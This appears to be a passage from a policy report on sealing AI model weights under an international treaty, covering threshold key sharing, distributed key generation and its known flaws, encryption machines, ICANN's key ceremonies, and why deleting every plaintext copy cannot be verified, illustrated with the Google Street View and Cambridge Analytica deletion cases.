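| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 1 in 860 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.06% | 1 in 870,000 |
| US and 5 of 8 others | 5.0% | 1 in 1.3 million |
| US, China and 4 of 7 others | 9.8% | 1 in 2.1 million |
| 9 of 9 | 37% | 1 in 512 billion |

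A six-of-nine split is safer than a three-of-three split against both unauthorized opening and loss, so having more holders helps. Making any one holder indispensable increases the risk of loss. In MacAskill's scheme, giving the United States a veto raises the chance of loss from 0.06% to 5%, almost entirely because the United States might lose its own shares.

An accidental loss matters less if the parties never expect to run the model safely. It only brings forward a deletion that some of them wanted anyway, whereas a theft could put the model back into use, so they might prefer a strict quorum. But a lost share may turn up again, or its holder may be lying about the loss, so the parties should not count it as destroyed when judging whether the weights are gone.

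A holder can also protect its share against loss by keeping a second copy. If all three holders do this and each copy has the same 5% risks of loss and theft, the chance of losing the key at three out of three falls to about 0.7%, the same as for two out of three with single copies. The chance of theft rises to 0.09%, which is still much lower than at two out of three, and every holder keeps its veto. But a holder who wants to erase the weights must destroy both copies.

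All these figures assume that key holders run into problems independently, which is optimistic. Benaloh and colleagues found that election trustees typically run identical software, so a single flaw could expose every key. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, the system allowed for a quorum smaller than the full set of trustees, but the election administrator kept the trustees' devices and backup copies of their keys in a safe, so one office had custody of everything regardless of the quorum. Organisers have a strong incentive to collect copies like this because they are likely to be blamed if a volunteer loses a key. A treaty secretariat would have much the same incentive.

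The risks also grow with time, and the parties may need to keep the weights sealed for decades. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share each year and nobody replaces missing shares, each has a 40% chance of losing it within ten years. If rebuilding the key takes six of nine shares, the chance of losing the key is then 52%. If each share also has a 5% chance of being stolen each year, thieves have a 10% chance of collecting the six they need over the same ten years.

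Shamir proposed periodically issuing new shares of the same secret. In the small example, the holders could add the line 3x to the original 11 + 5x. The new line, 11 + 8x, still hides 11, but the shares change from 16, 4 and 9 to 2, 10 and 1. A thief who combined the first holder's old share, 16, with the second holder's new one, 10, would get 5 instead of 11. Thieves therefore have to steal a full quorum between one refresh and the next. If the parties refreshed the shares every year and replaced any that were missing, the ten-year chance of loss with a six-of-nine quorum would fall from 52% to 0.6%, and the chance of theft from 10% to about 0.001%.

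Six old shares from the same year still recover the key after a refresh, so the holders must destroy their old shares each time. To erase the weights later, the parties must destroy the current shares and be confident that, for each earlier set, no more than five holders kept a copy.

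## Sealing the weights so that no party ever holds the whole key

In Shamir's scheme, whoever creates the shares also knows the secret. Rivals sealing a model can't give that job to one of themselves, and they would struggle to find an outsider they all trust. They can instead create the key jointly, so that it exists only as shares from the start. Cryptographers have known how to do this since the early 1990s. It works well for a short key, but the parties also have to encrypt a terabyte of weights, and the usual method puts a whole key back on a single machine.

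### Committing to a file

The owner first publishes a hash of the weights file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 bits long, that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but any machine that later receives the file can recompute the hash and detect a swap. The owner should publish the hash before learning which tests the inspectors will run, so that the owner can't choose a file to suit the tests.

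An owner could still publish the hash of a weaker model, or of a terabyte of zeros, and every later check of the hash would succeed. The hash is also little help in finding stray copies, because it matches only exact ones. A thief who changes a single weight gets a different hash and a model that works just as well.

### Making a key that nobody has seen

In distributed key generation, each holder deals shares of its own secret, and the joint key is the sum of those secrets. Suppose three holders want a quorum of two, again using whole numbers that wrap round at 17. Each draws a random line, keeps it secret, and sends one point on it to each of the others. Each holder then adds up the points it has, including its own.

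| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on holder 1's line, 3 + 4x | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| Points on holder 2's line, 7 + 2x | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Points on holder 3's line, 1 + 16x | 0 | 16 | 15 |
| Sum (the holder's share) | 16 | 4 | 9 |

The three lines add up to 11 + 5x, so any two holders can combine their shares to recover the key, 11, which nobody has computed before then.

A dishonest holder could send out points that don't lie on one line. The quorum might then recover the wrong key years later, when it is too late to find out who cheated. Feldman's verifiable secret sharing, from 1987, lets each holder check its points when they arrive. Each holder publishes its own secret and slope disguised as powers of an agreed number. For example, the number could be 8, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by 103. Holder 1, whose secret is 3 and slope is 4,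 publishes 8³, which reduces to 100, and 8⁴, which reduces to 79. Holder 2 has privately received 11, which should equal 3 + 4 + 4. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so holder 2 works out 100 × 79 × 79, which reduces to 23, and confirms that 8¹¹ also reduces to 23. If holder 1 had sent 12 instead, holder 2 would have calculated 8¹², which reduces to 81 and doesn't match.

Anyone can find the 3 behind the 100 by trial when the numbers are this small, but nobody can do it at realistic sizes on today's computers. A large quantum computer could, and the published values would still be on record. Feldman's check therefore gives up some of the protection of Shamir's scheme, where extra computing power doesn't help an attacker. Pedersen's version mixes a second random number into each published value, so the value is consistent with every possible secret. Someone who built a quantum computer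 twenty years later would learn nothing about the secret from the published values, though a cheat who had one during the ceremony could still hand out false shares.

### How the last holder to publish can take the key

Pedersen also devised the procedure of adding up everyone's secrets, but its basic form has a flaw. Benaloh and colleagues describe an attack on three holders with a quorum of three. The cheating holder waits until the others have published their disguised secrets, then chooses a joint key, divides the disguised version of that key by the others' values, and publishes the result as its own contribution. It doesn't know the secret behind that value, but it can invent points that pass the honest holder's check. The cheating holder then knows the whole key, and the record of the ceremony looks normal.

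This attack works whenever the honest holders have too few points between them to reconstruct the colluding holders' secrets. With a quorum of six out of nine, four colluding holders are enough, because the five honest holders are one point short. Four holders can also block a quorum, so a group that was only supposed to be able to destroy the weights could end up able to open them.

The parties can easily prevent the attack once they know about it. Each holder can publish a hash of its values before anyone reveals theirs, or prove mathematically that it knows the secret behind what it published. But an earlier paper on election software overlooked the attack in its security proof. The voting system Belenios, which cited that paper, avoided the flaw because its programmers had implemented the scheme slightly differently.

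Katz, in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation*, found that most protocols of this type have one of two other weaknesses: one dishonest party can bias the key, or one can stop the group from producing a key. Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk (2007) showed in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* that some uses, including a common kind of digital signature, tolerate a biased key. For a treaty, a protocol that one party can block is probably the better choice, because everyone can see the sabotage and start again. A saboteur that saw each key before the others could force restarts until it got one it liked, but even a thousand restarts would let it choose only about ten bits of a 256-bit key.

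All this only protects holders that control their own machines. The organisers of an election at the Belgian university UCLouvain gave trustees laptops without hard disks or network hardware, started them from CDs, and destroyed the CDs afterwards. The program was short enough for experts to read during the meeting, but it used the simple protocol that requires every share. Protocols that allow smaller quorums need several rounds of messages and much longer code, which Benaloh and colleagues think even an expert might be uncomfortable reviewing on the day. Governments have an advantage over election volunteers because each can write its own program in advance and bring its own computer.

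### The 32 bytes on the encrypting machine

Anyone can encrypt with the joint key's public half, but decrypting takes the private half, which exists only as shares. Public-key encryption is far too slow for a terabyte, so the sealing machine generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it, using a fast symmetric cipher. It then encrypts, or wraps, the data key with the joint public key and wipes the unencrypted copy. To decrypt the weights, a quorum of share holders first unwraps the data key.

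While the machine is working, the whole data key is in its memory. Anyone who copies it there can decrypt the weights without the joint key or the quorum, whatever the holders do later to protect their shares. An owner that controlled the machine would need to hide only a 32-byte key instead of a terabyte of weights, and a person could memorise that key as 24 ordinary words.

The machine could also hide the data key in the ciphertext. Ciphers often use an extra random value for each stretch of a file, and a rigged machine could replace some of these values with a copy of the data key, encrypted so that only the owner could read it. The values would still look random, so the owner's rivals would store the ciphertext without noticing the key inside it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) treats any freely chosen value in a data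 centre's traffic as a possible hiding place. To remove the machine's choice, the two sides jointly generate any value that needn't be secret. Each publishes the hash of a random number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. A sealing machine could use a running count instead.

The holders could also avoid ever assembling a data key. In one common encryption method, the cipher turns the key and a running count into a stream of random-looking bits, which the machine adds to the file. The holders could compute the stream together from their shares and send only the stream to the sealing machine. To cheat, the machine would have to keep the stream, which is as long as the file, so the owner would again have a terabyte to hide. The difficulty is speed, because AES, the standard cipher, works in blocks of 16 bytes, and a terabyte contains 62.5 billion of them. Sealing the file would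 take 17 hours if the holders could jointly process a million blocks a second, and more than two months at 10,000 a second.

### A machine that both sides can accept

The parties could instead encrypt the weights on a machine that all of them have inspected, but inspecting it well enough is hard. Cankaya and colleagues cite the conclusion of a 2026 survey that no single method of checking a chip is enough against a highly capable adversary. An attacker can hide a flaw in a purchased part of the design, alter the chemical doping of a few transistors, or swap the piece of silicon inside the package. Nobody can patch such a flaw afterwards. Trusted execution environments, the protected areas on some commercial chips, don't avoid this problem, because the parties would have to trust the manufacturer.

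*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. An owner with that budget could afford to tamper with a chip factory just to compromise one sealing machine.

Rival blocs may do better with hardware that neither side fully trusts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests passing everything through two chips that follow the same specification, one made by each bloc. If their outputs differ, the device locks down. The chips could sit inside several nested enclosures, also built by different blocs. Other countries could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

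Checking that the chips' outputs match would stop one chip from hiding the data key in the ciphertext. It wouldn't stop a chip from storing the key or sending it out by radio, so the enclosures have to block signals and the parties have to burn both chips afterwards. That is affordable for a machine they use only once. Cankaya and colleagues add a way to monitor what leaves the room. A passive splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, divides the light in an optical fibre so that both sides receive the same signal. Each side can then check on its own computer that only the agreed data came out. They designed this for data-centre traffic, but a sealing room has far less to monitor.

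### Encrypting in layers

If the parties can't agree on a machine, each can use its own. The owner encrypts the weights with its own key and passes the result to rival B, which encrypts it again with a second key. Rivals C and D each add another layer with their own keys. Each machine holds only its own party's key, so no machine can decrypt the final file alone. The owner has to go first, because otherwise a rival would receive the weights in plaintext.

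This solves the data-key problem but creates a new file at every stage, and each file is easier to open than the next.

| File that somebody keeps | Keys needed to open it |
|---|---|
| Original weights | None |
| After the owner's layer | Owner's |
| After B's layer | Owner's and B's |
| After C's layer | Owner's, B's and C's |
| After D's layer (the final ciphertext) | All four |

If the owner keeps the file from before B's turn, the owner can open the weights alone, despite the other three layers. If B keeps the file it passed to C, B and the owner can open the weights without C or D. With four layers, inspectors must therefore make sure four files are gone, including the original.

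The parties could reduce this risk by never storing the intermediate files. They could connect the four machines in a row, remove all the disks, and pass the weights through them in small pieces. A machine with a gigabyte of memory could keep at most a thousandth of a one-terabyte file. Inspectors would look for hidden storage, which is easier than looking for 32 bytes, although a terabyte also fits in a very small space.

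Losing any one layer's key destroys the weights, as with a key that needs every share. However, a group can share the key to a layer. Under the earlier rule, which requires the United States, China and any four of seven other parties, there could be three layers, with the seven sharing the key to the third. The seven would face the data-key problem again when they encrypted their layer, but someone who stole that key would still need the keys to the other two layers.

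### Checking that it is the right model

Even a perfectly sealed file may not contain the real model. The owner might substitute random data to keep its rivals from having a say over the real model, or to get that model off the list of things to inspect. Catching the substitution protects the parties that hope to open the model one day. It doesn't help them find hidden copies, because an owner with a hidden copy can seal the genuine file and still have the model.

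The most direct check is to run the model under supervision before sealing it. *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries* describes how a customer can test software without seeing the source code. The customer's agent works on the supplier's premises and runs whatever tests the customer wants, while the supplier can read and block everything the agent sends out. The customer can confirm that the final certificate came from its agent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for AI, in which inspectors can query a model through an approved program but cannot read its weights. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

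If a model was on sale before the agreement, the inspectors could repeat old questions and compare the answers with those that customers had kept. The answers won't match word for word, since models usually choose words partly at random and small differences between chips can change the result. Inspectors would have to compare many answers, or the probabilities the model gives to each word. An unreleased model has no such history, so although tests can show that the file contains a capable model, the owner may have substituted a slightly older one.

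The test machine and the sealing machine each compute the hash of the file they load. If both hashes match the one the owner published, parties who trust both machines can conclude that the sealed file is the one they tested.

Verifiable encryption could remove some of that trust. It pairs a ciphertext with a mathematical proof that the contents meet a stated condition, without revealing them. Here the condition would be that the file decrypts to data with the published hash. Such proofs are practical for a secret as short as the data key, but proving this for the full terabyte would take far more computation than encrypting it.

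A cruder method is to encrypt the file ten times, each with a different data key. The inspectors pick nine of the encrypted copies at random, and a second machine decrypts them and checks their hashes. If the owner slipped in one fake, there is only a one-in-ten chance that it stays sealed. But each of the nine decrypted files is another plaintext copy, and its key still opens the matching ciphertext, so the parties would have to destroy a great deal of equipment afterwards.

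### Storing the ciphertext

Losing every copy of the ciphertext destroys the weights as surely as losing the key, so several parties should store it and be able to check on one another. A proof of retrievability lets them check without sending the whole file. The checker asks for randomly chosen pieces, and the custodian returns them with a short proof that they belong to the file with the registered fingerprint. By the formula Cankaya and colleagues use for spot checks, 3,200 random requests have a 96% chance of catching a custodian that has lost 0.1% of the pieces, however large the file is. Storing some redundant data with the file makes smaller losses repairable.

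A 2026 proposal for "proof of retention" would apply this method to retired AI models, so that a laboratory couldn't secretly delete one it had promised to keep. The laboratory would register a fingerprint when it archived the model and regularly publish a proof that it still had the file. Storage would cost about $10,000 over thirty years. The proposal acknowledges that a laboratory could register and keep a file of zeros instead, so an outside auditor would have to confirm that the fingerprint belonged to a real model.

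The proposal also needs a change to work for sealed weights. A laboratory that can answer questions about the original file still has that file, which sealing is meant to prevent. The parties should register the fingerprint of the ciphertext and rely on the test run and the hashes to connect it to the model.

### How ICANN guards the internet's root key

The closest working example of such a ceremony protects the domain name system, the internet's address book. ICANN, which coordinates the system, uses a root key to sign the data at the top of the system so that computers can detect forged addresses. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the rules for this key. The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules at two sites, in Virginia and California. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by one of the outside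 participants, the modules never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering.

Each site has seven crypto officers, and three of them must take part to activate a module. Another seven people hold shares of the storage key that decrypts the backups, and any five of them can recover that key. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists all 21 people by name. They live in 17 countries, including China and the United States. They may not be affiliated with ICANN, with the ICANN body that operates the key, or with Verisign, ICANN's partner in managing the root. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, they are unpaid volunteers who have passed a background check.

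ICANN publishes an unusually full record of each ceremony. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) covers the one held in California on 12 August 2026 and provides the script with notes made on the day, footage from three cameras, device logs, and the signing computer's operating system with its hash. The staff also destroyed two old modules and published a certificate. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) shows that they had destroyed another pair in Virginia in April.

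ICANN's custody rules would suit a treaty well. Staff carry backups between sites in sealed, numbered bags, and a new key can't enter service until every site has received its copy. If staff lose track of a package on the way, they must treat the key inside as compromised and never use it. Each holder of a recovery share must prove every year that they still have the share. Parties sealing a model could keep the owner's declared copies under guard until every key holder had taken its share home and checked it. If a share went missing on the way, they could start again with a new key, but they would also have to destroy the first ciphertext because the old key would still decrypt it.

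But each module holds the whole root key, so everyone has to trust the modules and their manufacturers. The five-of-seven scheme protects only the storage key for the backups, much as a joint key would protect the data key for sealed weights. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, an option the US government considered in 2008, would have given separate organisations shares of the root key itself.

The cards that activate the modules also stay in ICANN's buildings. The crypto officers take home only the keys to the deposit boxes that hold the cards, and the policy prints the PIN for every card, 11223344. An operator who broke open three boxes would therefore have both the cards and the PIN. The cameras, witnesses and numbered bags make it hard to do this unnoticed, and that may be enough for the root key, because ICANN can replace a key it no longer trusts. JPRS, the Japanese domain registry, reports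 in its notice *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that ICANN switched to a new root key on 11 October 2026 and plans to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027. But nobody can revoke a data key, and anyone who has both the key and a copy of the ciphertext has the weights for good, so treaty holders should keep their shares on their own territory.

### Refreshing the shares

Once the holders have taken their shares home, they can refresh them periodically using the method Shamir proposed, now called proactive secret sharing. Feldman's check works here too. In the earlier example the holders added the line 3x, so the dealer would publish 8⁰, which is 1, and 8³, which wraps to 100. Everyone can see from the 1 that the new line hides zero, so the dealer isn't secretly changing the key.

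The holders can also use a refresh to remove a member, by leaving it out when they create the new shares. Benaloh and colleagues describe this for a failed device, but it would also work for a country that had left the agreement. The quorum stays the same, so removing a holder lowers the blocking number by one until the others admit a replacement.

The holders still have to destroy their old shares at each refresh. Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026) note in *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures* that this is unavoidable on ordinary computers, and they propose a scheme that removes the need by using quantum computers and cryptographic tools that nobody yet uses in practice. Until such a scheme is practical, every refresh depends on the kind of unverifiable deletion that split-key custody was supposed to avoid, although an attacker would need a full quorum of old shares to exploit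 it.

Refreshing the shares also doesn't protect against a stolen data key. If someone copied the 32-byte data key from the sealing machine, that copy will still open the file even if the holders replace the shares of the joint key every month. Encrypting the weights again with a new data key doesn't help either if the thief has a copy of the old ciphertext.

### Where the standards stand

Threshold cryptography lets several parties use a key without assembling it, and NIST has started a public review of such schemes. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited teams to submit designs. Teams must first present a preview, and NIST held three rounds of previews during the year, with 26, 10 and 24 write-ups. After the third round ended in October, NIST had still not set deadlines for the full packages of specifications, working code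 and test results.

About two thirds of the 60 write-ups concern digital signatures, which cannot seal a file. The rest include two designs for running AES on a split key, one for distributed key generation, and one for verifiable secret sharing. A few others would let a quorum decrypt with public-key methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The parties would need such methods to wrap a data key that must stay secret for decades.

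The review will lead to a report on the submissions. Brandao and Peralta say the report may include recommendations for future processes, so a standard is still some way off. A Chinese key holder might not want an American standard anyway, and would probably benefit more from the published code and from cryptographers around the world trying to break it.

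## Plaintext copies made before encryption

Even if the parties generate the key flawlessly and encrypt the right file on an honest machine, they have dealt only with the copies of the weights that the owner gave them. Any copy that the owner made earlier and kept back still works. This is the most serious objection to split-key custody. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Before sealing, the weights existed in plaintext and the owner could copy them.
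2. Encrypting a file creates a new file and leaves earlier copies as they were.
3. Destroying a key makes unreadable only the files that somebody encrypted with it.
4. A single plaintext copy is enough to run the model.
5. The other parties cannot establish that no plaintext copy is left.

Therefore, after the parties destroy the key, the owner may still have a working model, and its rivals cannot rule this out.

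The owner of an existing model has already had the chance to copy its unencrypted weights. An agreement could remove that chance only for future models, for instance by requiring developers to encrypt weights from the start of training.

The claims about encryption and keys are nearly true by definition. Some programs replace a file with its encrypted version, but they affect only that file on that drive.

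One secret copy is not quite enough by itself, because the owner also needs chips to run it. Barnett thinks a dangerous frontier model could very likely run on a cluster too small for monitors to cover. If the agreement did track such small clusters, a secret copy would be harder to use, but the owner could still keep it until the agreement collapsed.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the remaining claim, that rivals can't establish that every copy is gone. It applies to honest owners too. Barnett notes that it could be infeasible to verify to other states that all copies had been deleted "even if they had been."

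### Why nobody can prove that a copy is gone

An owner cannot prove that it has no copy of a file, because anyone with a copy can ignore it and do whatever someone without one could do. Proofs of retrievability can show only that a custodian has a file, which it proves by answering questions that no one could answer without it.

An owner who keeps a single copy of the weights where an inspection doesn't reach, and wipes the rest, can run the same programs on the same machines and give the same answers as an owner who has wiped every copy. The dishonest owner therefore passes any test with exactly the same probability as the honest one. Asking more questions or using cleverer mathematics doesn't help inspectors, because the hidden copy plays no part in the exchange.

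This reasoning assumes that the owner has storage outside the inspectors' reach. Inspectors can sometimes rule out such storage for a single device whose total memory they know, as proofs of secure erasure require, but they can't do so for a company, let alone a country. In a physical search, unlike an exchange of messages, inspectors may find a hidden drive, but they can rule out copies only in the places they search.

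### Deletion that quantum physics can certify

Cryptographers have found a way round this obstacle for data in quantum form. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, explain the idea with a locked safe. Someone who receives the safe without its key and then gives it back can't see the contents, even if the key later becomes public. Returning an ordinary encrypted file doesn't give the same assurance, because the recipient could keep a copy and open it once they have the key.

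The scheme uses quantum states, which in general nobody can copy. The sender stores a random bit in each of a long series of particles, choosing at random between two ways of storing it and keeping the choices secret. Reading a particle the wrong way gives a random result and destroys the bit. The bits stored one way scramble the message, and those stored the other way serve as a check.

To delete the message, the recipient reads every particle the second way and reports the results. This destroys the hidden bits needed to unscramble the message. The sender then compares the reported check bits with the originals. A recipient who had read every particle the first way, to save the message, would get each check bit right only half the time, so the chance of getting all 50 check bits right is about 1 in 10^15. A recipient might read a few particles the first way and still pass the check, so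 the sender scrambles the message with a hash of the hidden bits, which makes knowing only a few of them useless.

The security proof uses a form of the uncertainty principle. When n particles can each be read in two ways, the uncertainties about the two sets of bits must add up to at least n bits. A recipient who can predict the check bits well must therefore know little about the bits that hide the message. Broadbent and Islam conclude that there is only a negligible probability that anyone can both pass the check and recover the message once the key is revealed. Honest users need only equipment that prepares and measures single particles, and the certificate is an ordinary string of bits.

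*Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the method to public-key encryption and to senders who can transmit only ordinary data. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes later extensions that keep a deleted message hidden even from someone with unlimited computing power. In all of these schemes, the recipient holds a quantum ciphertext.

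None of this helps with weights that already existed as an ordinary file. The guarantee of certified deletion covers only a recipient who has never had the ciphertext and the key at the same time. Broadbent and Islam point out that someone with both could read the message without disturbing the ciphertext and then produce a valid certificate of deletion. A model's owner could keep a copy even more easily, since it had the plaintext before it was encrypted.

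Certified deletion might be more useful for key shares. A key holder doesn't need to read its share until the weights are opened, so the parties could hand out shares in quantum form, keep the means of reading them elsewhere, and later demand proof of deletion. However, each holder would have to keep the quantum states undisturbed for as long as the weights stayed sealed, which might be decades.

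### Where copies come from

In August 2026, Barnett called the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem" and attributed it to the many replicas and checkpoints made during training. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole process might not be enough to verify deletion, because someone, most easily the developer, could still extract the weights through a side channel, a physical trace of the computation such as a chip's power use. Barnett raises side channels only as a possibility, but most developers don't need one because they can read their own weights directly.

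Barnett rates the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If somebody trains one, inspectors should at least monitor what the developer runs on its chips and watch for anyone copying the weights elsewhere. Even that may fail, because someone may have copied them before the monitoring began.

By the time an agreement takes effect, an owner may have to account for six kinds of copy.

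| Kind of copy | Why it exists | Who could account for it |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas | Training uses many instances at once | The owner |
| Checkpoints | A crash would otherwise waste the training run | The owner |
| Backups | The weights are expensive to replace | The owner and its storage providers |
| Deployment servers | Customers use the model in many places | The owner and its cloud companies |
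| Partners' copies | Other organisations run the model themselves | Each partner |
| Stolen copies | A thief or spy took them | Only the thief |

Replicas are probably the least troublesome copies. They sit in working memory, which loses its contents when the power is off. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights must be split across at least thirteen of them. The slice on any one chip is of little use alone. Checkpoints and backups are different because the owner made them to last.

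An owner who gives partners copies of the weights loses control of them. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on privacy tests under European data-protection guidelines, treats sharing weights with a known partner as an irreversible release, just like publishing them openly. A treaty body would need a separate assurance from every partner, including any in countries that hadn't joined the treaty. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop a small group from spreading the weights further, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody in the group had already copied them.

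An owner may not know that a copy was stolen, and can't be confident that thieves will delete it if paid. Investigators established that the ransomware gang LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after victims had paid, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. A dishonest owner might also keep a copy and claim that thieves took it. How to judge such a claim is an open question, as is how far inspectors could rely on an inventory that each owner declared when the agreement took effect.

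### Remnants that still matter

An owner could erase every exact copy of a model and still keep most of its value, so the agreement has to specify which remnants it covers.

A compressed version of the model plainly should count as a copy. Developers often make a model cheaper to run by storing each weight with less precision, which usually reduces quality somewhat. Cutting each weight from eight bits to four makes the file half as large. The smaller file has a different hash but is the same model for most purposes. It is also easier to steal, which is the subject of a 2026 paper by Brown, Rivera and colleagues that Barnett cites.

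The same applies to most fine-tuned variants, which are models a developer has trained a little further for a particular job. They usually retain much of the original's general ability. Sometimes the developer stores only the changes, in a small separate file. That file is useless without the original, so inspectors could ignore it if they were sure the original was gone.

An early checkpoint is less capable than the finished model, but its owner can resume training from it. Suppose a model took 10^26 FLOP to train. From a checkpoint saved 99% of the way through, the owner would need another 10^24 FLOP to finish, which sixteen H100 chips could supply in about two years. From the halfway point, the owner would need fifty times as much compute. Finishing in the same two years would then take 800 chips, which inspectors are more likely to notice.

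The hardest case is a model trained on another model's outputs (distillation). The new model learns to imitate the old one's answers but may share none of its weights, so comparing files wouldn't reveal the connection. It will often be weaker than the original, but may come close on the kinds of tasks the outputs covered. An owner that had saved enough outputs could train the imitation even after sealing the original. If the agreement caps training compute and counts only the compute used for the imitation, the new model might comply. A limit on capability would work better, because evaluators could test the new model directly. It is a separate question whether they could tell from a model's outputs that somebody had used a sealed model to make it.

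A reasonable rule would treat a remnant as a copy if it exceeds the treaty threshold, or if its owner could bring it over the threshold with so little computing that inspectors might miss it. This would cover late checkpoints and compressed files, and exempt an early checkpoint or a stray slice from one chip. Evaluators would have to test doubtful cases, but they can test only remnants the owner has declared.

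### The odds that one copy survives

Suppose the weights have been in 100 storage places, and each independently has a 1% chance of still holding a copy after the owner has wiped it. The chance that all 100 are clean is 0.99^100, or 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one copy survives. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

| Storage places | 1% chance at each | 0.1% chance at each |
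|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |

To reduce the overall risk across 100 places to 5%, the owner would have to reduce the risk at each place to about 1 in 2,000. Destroying a split key allows much more room for error, because the key can be unrecoverable even if several holders secretly keep their shares, whereas one missed plaintext copy preserves the model.

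Google made a mistake of this kind after its Street View cars collected data from open wi-fi networks. In November 2010 it promised Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that it would delete the British data. In December it said it had done so, but in July 2012 it admitted that it still had a small portion, according to IAPP's *Google in breach of undertaking* (2012). The data was on discs from the vehicles. The ICO gave Google 35 days to destroy them and told it to report any more it found, according to Out-Law News' *Google escapes fine from ICO over Street View data collection*. Dark Reading's *Britain orders Google to delete Street View data* noted that the regulator was also concerned that Google might have overlooked other discs. Google missed some of the data even though it seems to have had little to gain from keeping it.

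The 63% figure depends on the places failing independently, and they may not, even if the owner is honest. If every place runs the same faulty wiping program, they may all fail together. In the extreme case, there would be a 1% chance that every place kept a copy and a 99% chance that none did.

This calculation does not work when the owner deliberately keeps a copy, because the owner makes one decision and chooses a place where inspectors are unlikely to look. Suppose its rivals think there is a 30% chance that it will do this successfully. Together with the 63% risk of an accident at the declared places, this makes the chance that a copy survives 74%. If inspectors then made sure that all 100 declared places were clean, the chance would fall only to 30%. They would learn nothing about the owner's honesty from the clean results, because a careful cheat would produce the same ones.

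Random sampling has the same weakness. Inspectors who search a random half of the declared places have a 50% chance of finding a single forgotten copy in one of them, but they cannot find a copy in a place the owner left off the list.

### Cambridge Analytica's certificate

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica wrongly assured Facebook that it had deleted user data. The academic Aleksandr Kogan had collected data on Facebook users and their friends through a personality quiz and passed some of it to the firm. Facebook (2018) said that when it learned of this in 2015, it demanded certificates of destruction from everyone who had received the data. Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and Christopher Wylie, who later became a whistleblower, certified that they had destroyed it. In March 2018, Facebook suspended the firm after receiving reports that some of the data still existed.

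Alexander Nix signed one certificate on about 3 April 2017 for SCL Elections, the firm's parent company. In a letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) quoted the certificate's claim that the data had been "accounted for and permanently deleted and destroyed from both active and redundant storage". Staff had searched the servers by keyword in early 2016 to find and delete the data. Around the time Nix signed, they were still running scripts to remove more of it from linked databases and backup files.

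The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) concluded that Cambridge Analytica had failed to delete all the data promptly, despite its assurances. Employees also told investigators that some models built from the data might have survived. Facebook had asked the firm to delete derivative data as well as the original. An agreement on weights would similarly have to cover fine-tuned and distilled models.

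The ICO did not accuse Nix of knowingly signing a false statement. Its evidence points at least partly to confusion, since staff emailed one another to ask whether they had deleted the data, and the company kept poor records. Such confusion would still be a problem for a treaty body, because even an honest official can't reliably certify deletion without knowing where the copies are.

Finding out took far more power than treaty inspectors are likely to have. The ICO searched the firm's offices under warrant and reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, equivalent to 700 copies of a one-terabyte model. It found data from Kogan's company or the firm in various places, including personal Gmail accounts, and could not always tell where the data had come from. Finally, it required the people it had contacted to certify that they had deleted what they held.

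Google admitted to the surviving data after the ICO, the British regulator, had reopened its investigation, and Facebook acted on reports from others. Neither Facebook nor the ICO found the data through a routine check.

### What sealing still achieves

A secret copy would be worth less to the owner than the model was before sealing. The owner could no longer sell access to it, build it into products or run it openly in its largest data centres, and could use it only for work that could be hidden. That would make the copy useless to a company that needs customers, but might matter little to a state that wanted it for espionage or weapons research. Barnett is particularly concerned about models that can automate AI research, because running them could drive rapid progress without any large training run.

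Once the weights are sealed, an owner who keeps a hidden copy also depends on everyone who knows about it to stay silent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, with strong precedents. Suppose each person who knows about the copy has a 2% chance each year of revealing it. If twenty people know, there is a 98% chance that at least one will talk within ten years. If only three know, the chance is 45%. An owner would pick loyal people, so the real risk may be lower. The easiest way to keep the group small is to leave the copy unused, because more people are likely to find out once the model is put to work.

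If a government seals its models in good faith and wipes every copy it knows of, a less honest successor will find it much harder to break the agreement. The successor would need the other key holders' consent, an overlooked copy, or a new training run. Rivals benefit from this even though they can't verify it.

Encryption also makes theft harder, because the known storage sites now hold only ciphertext. This helps even if the owner secretly kept a plaintext copy, since a thief would have to find it.

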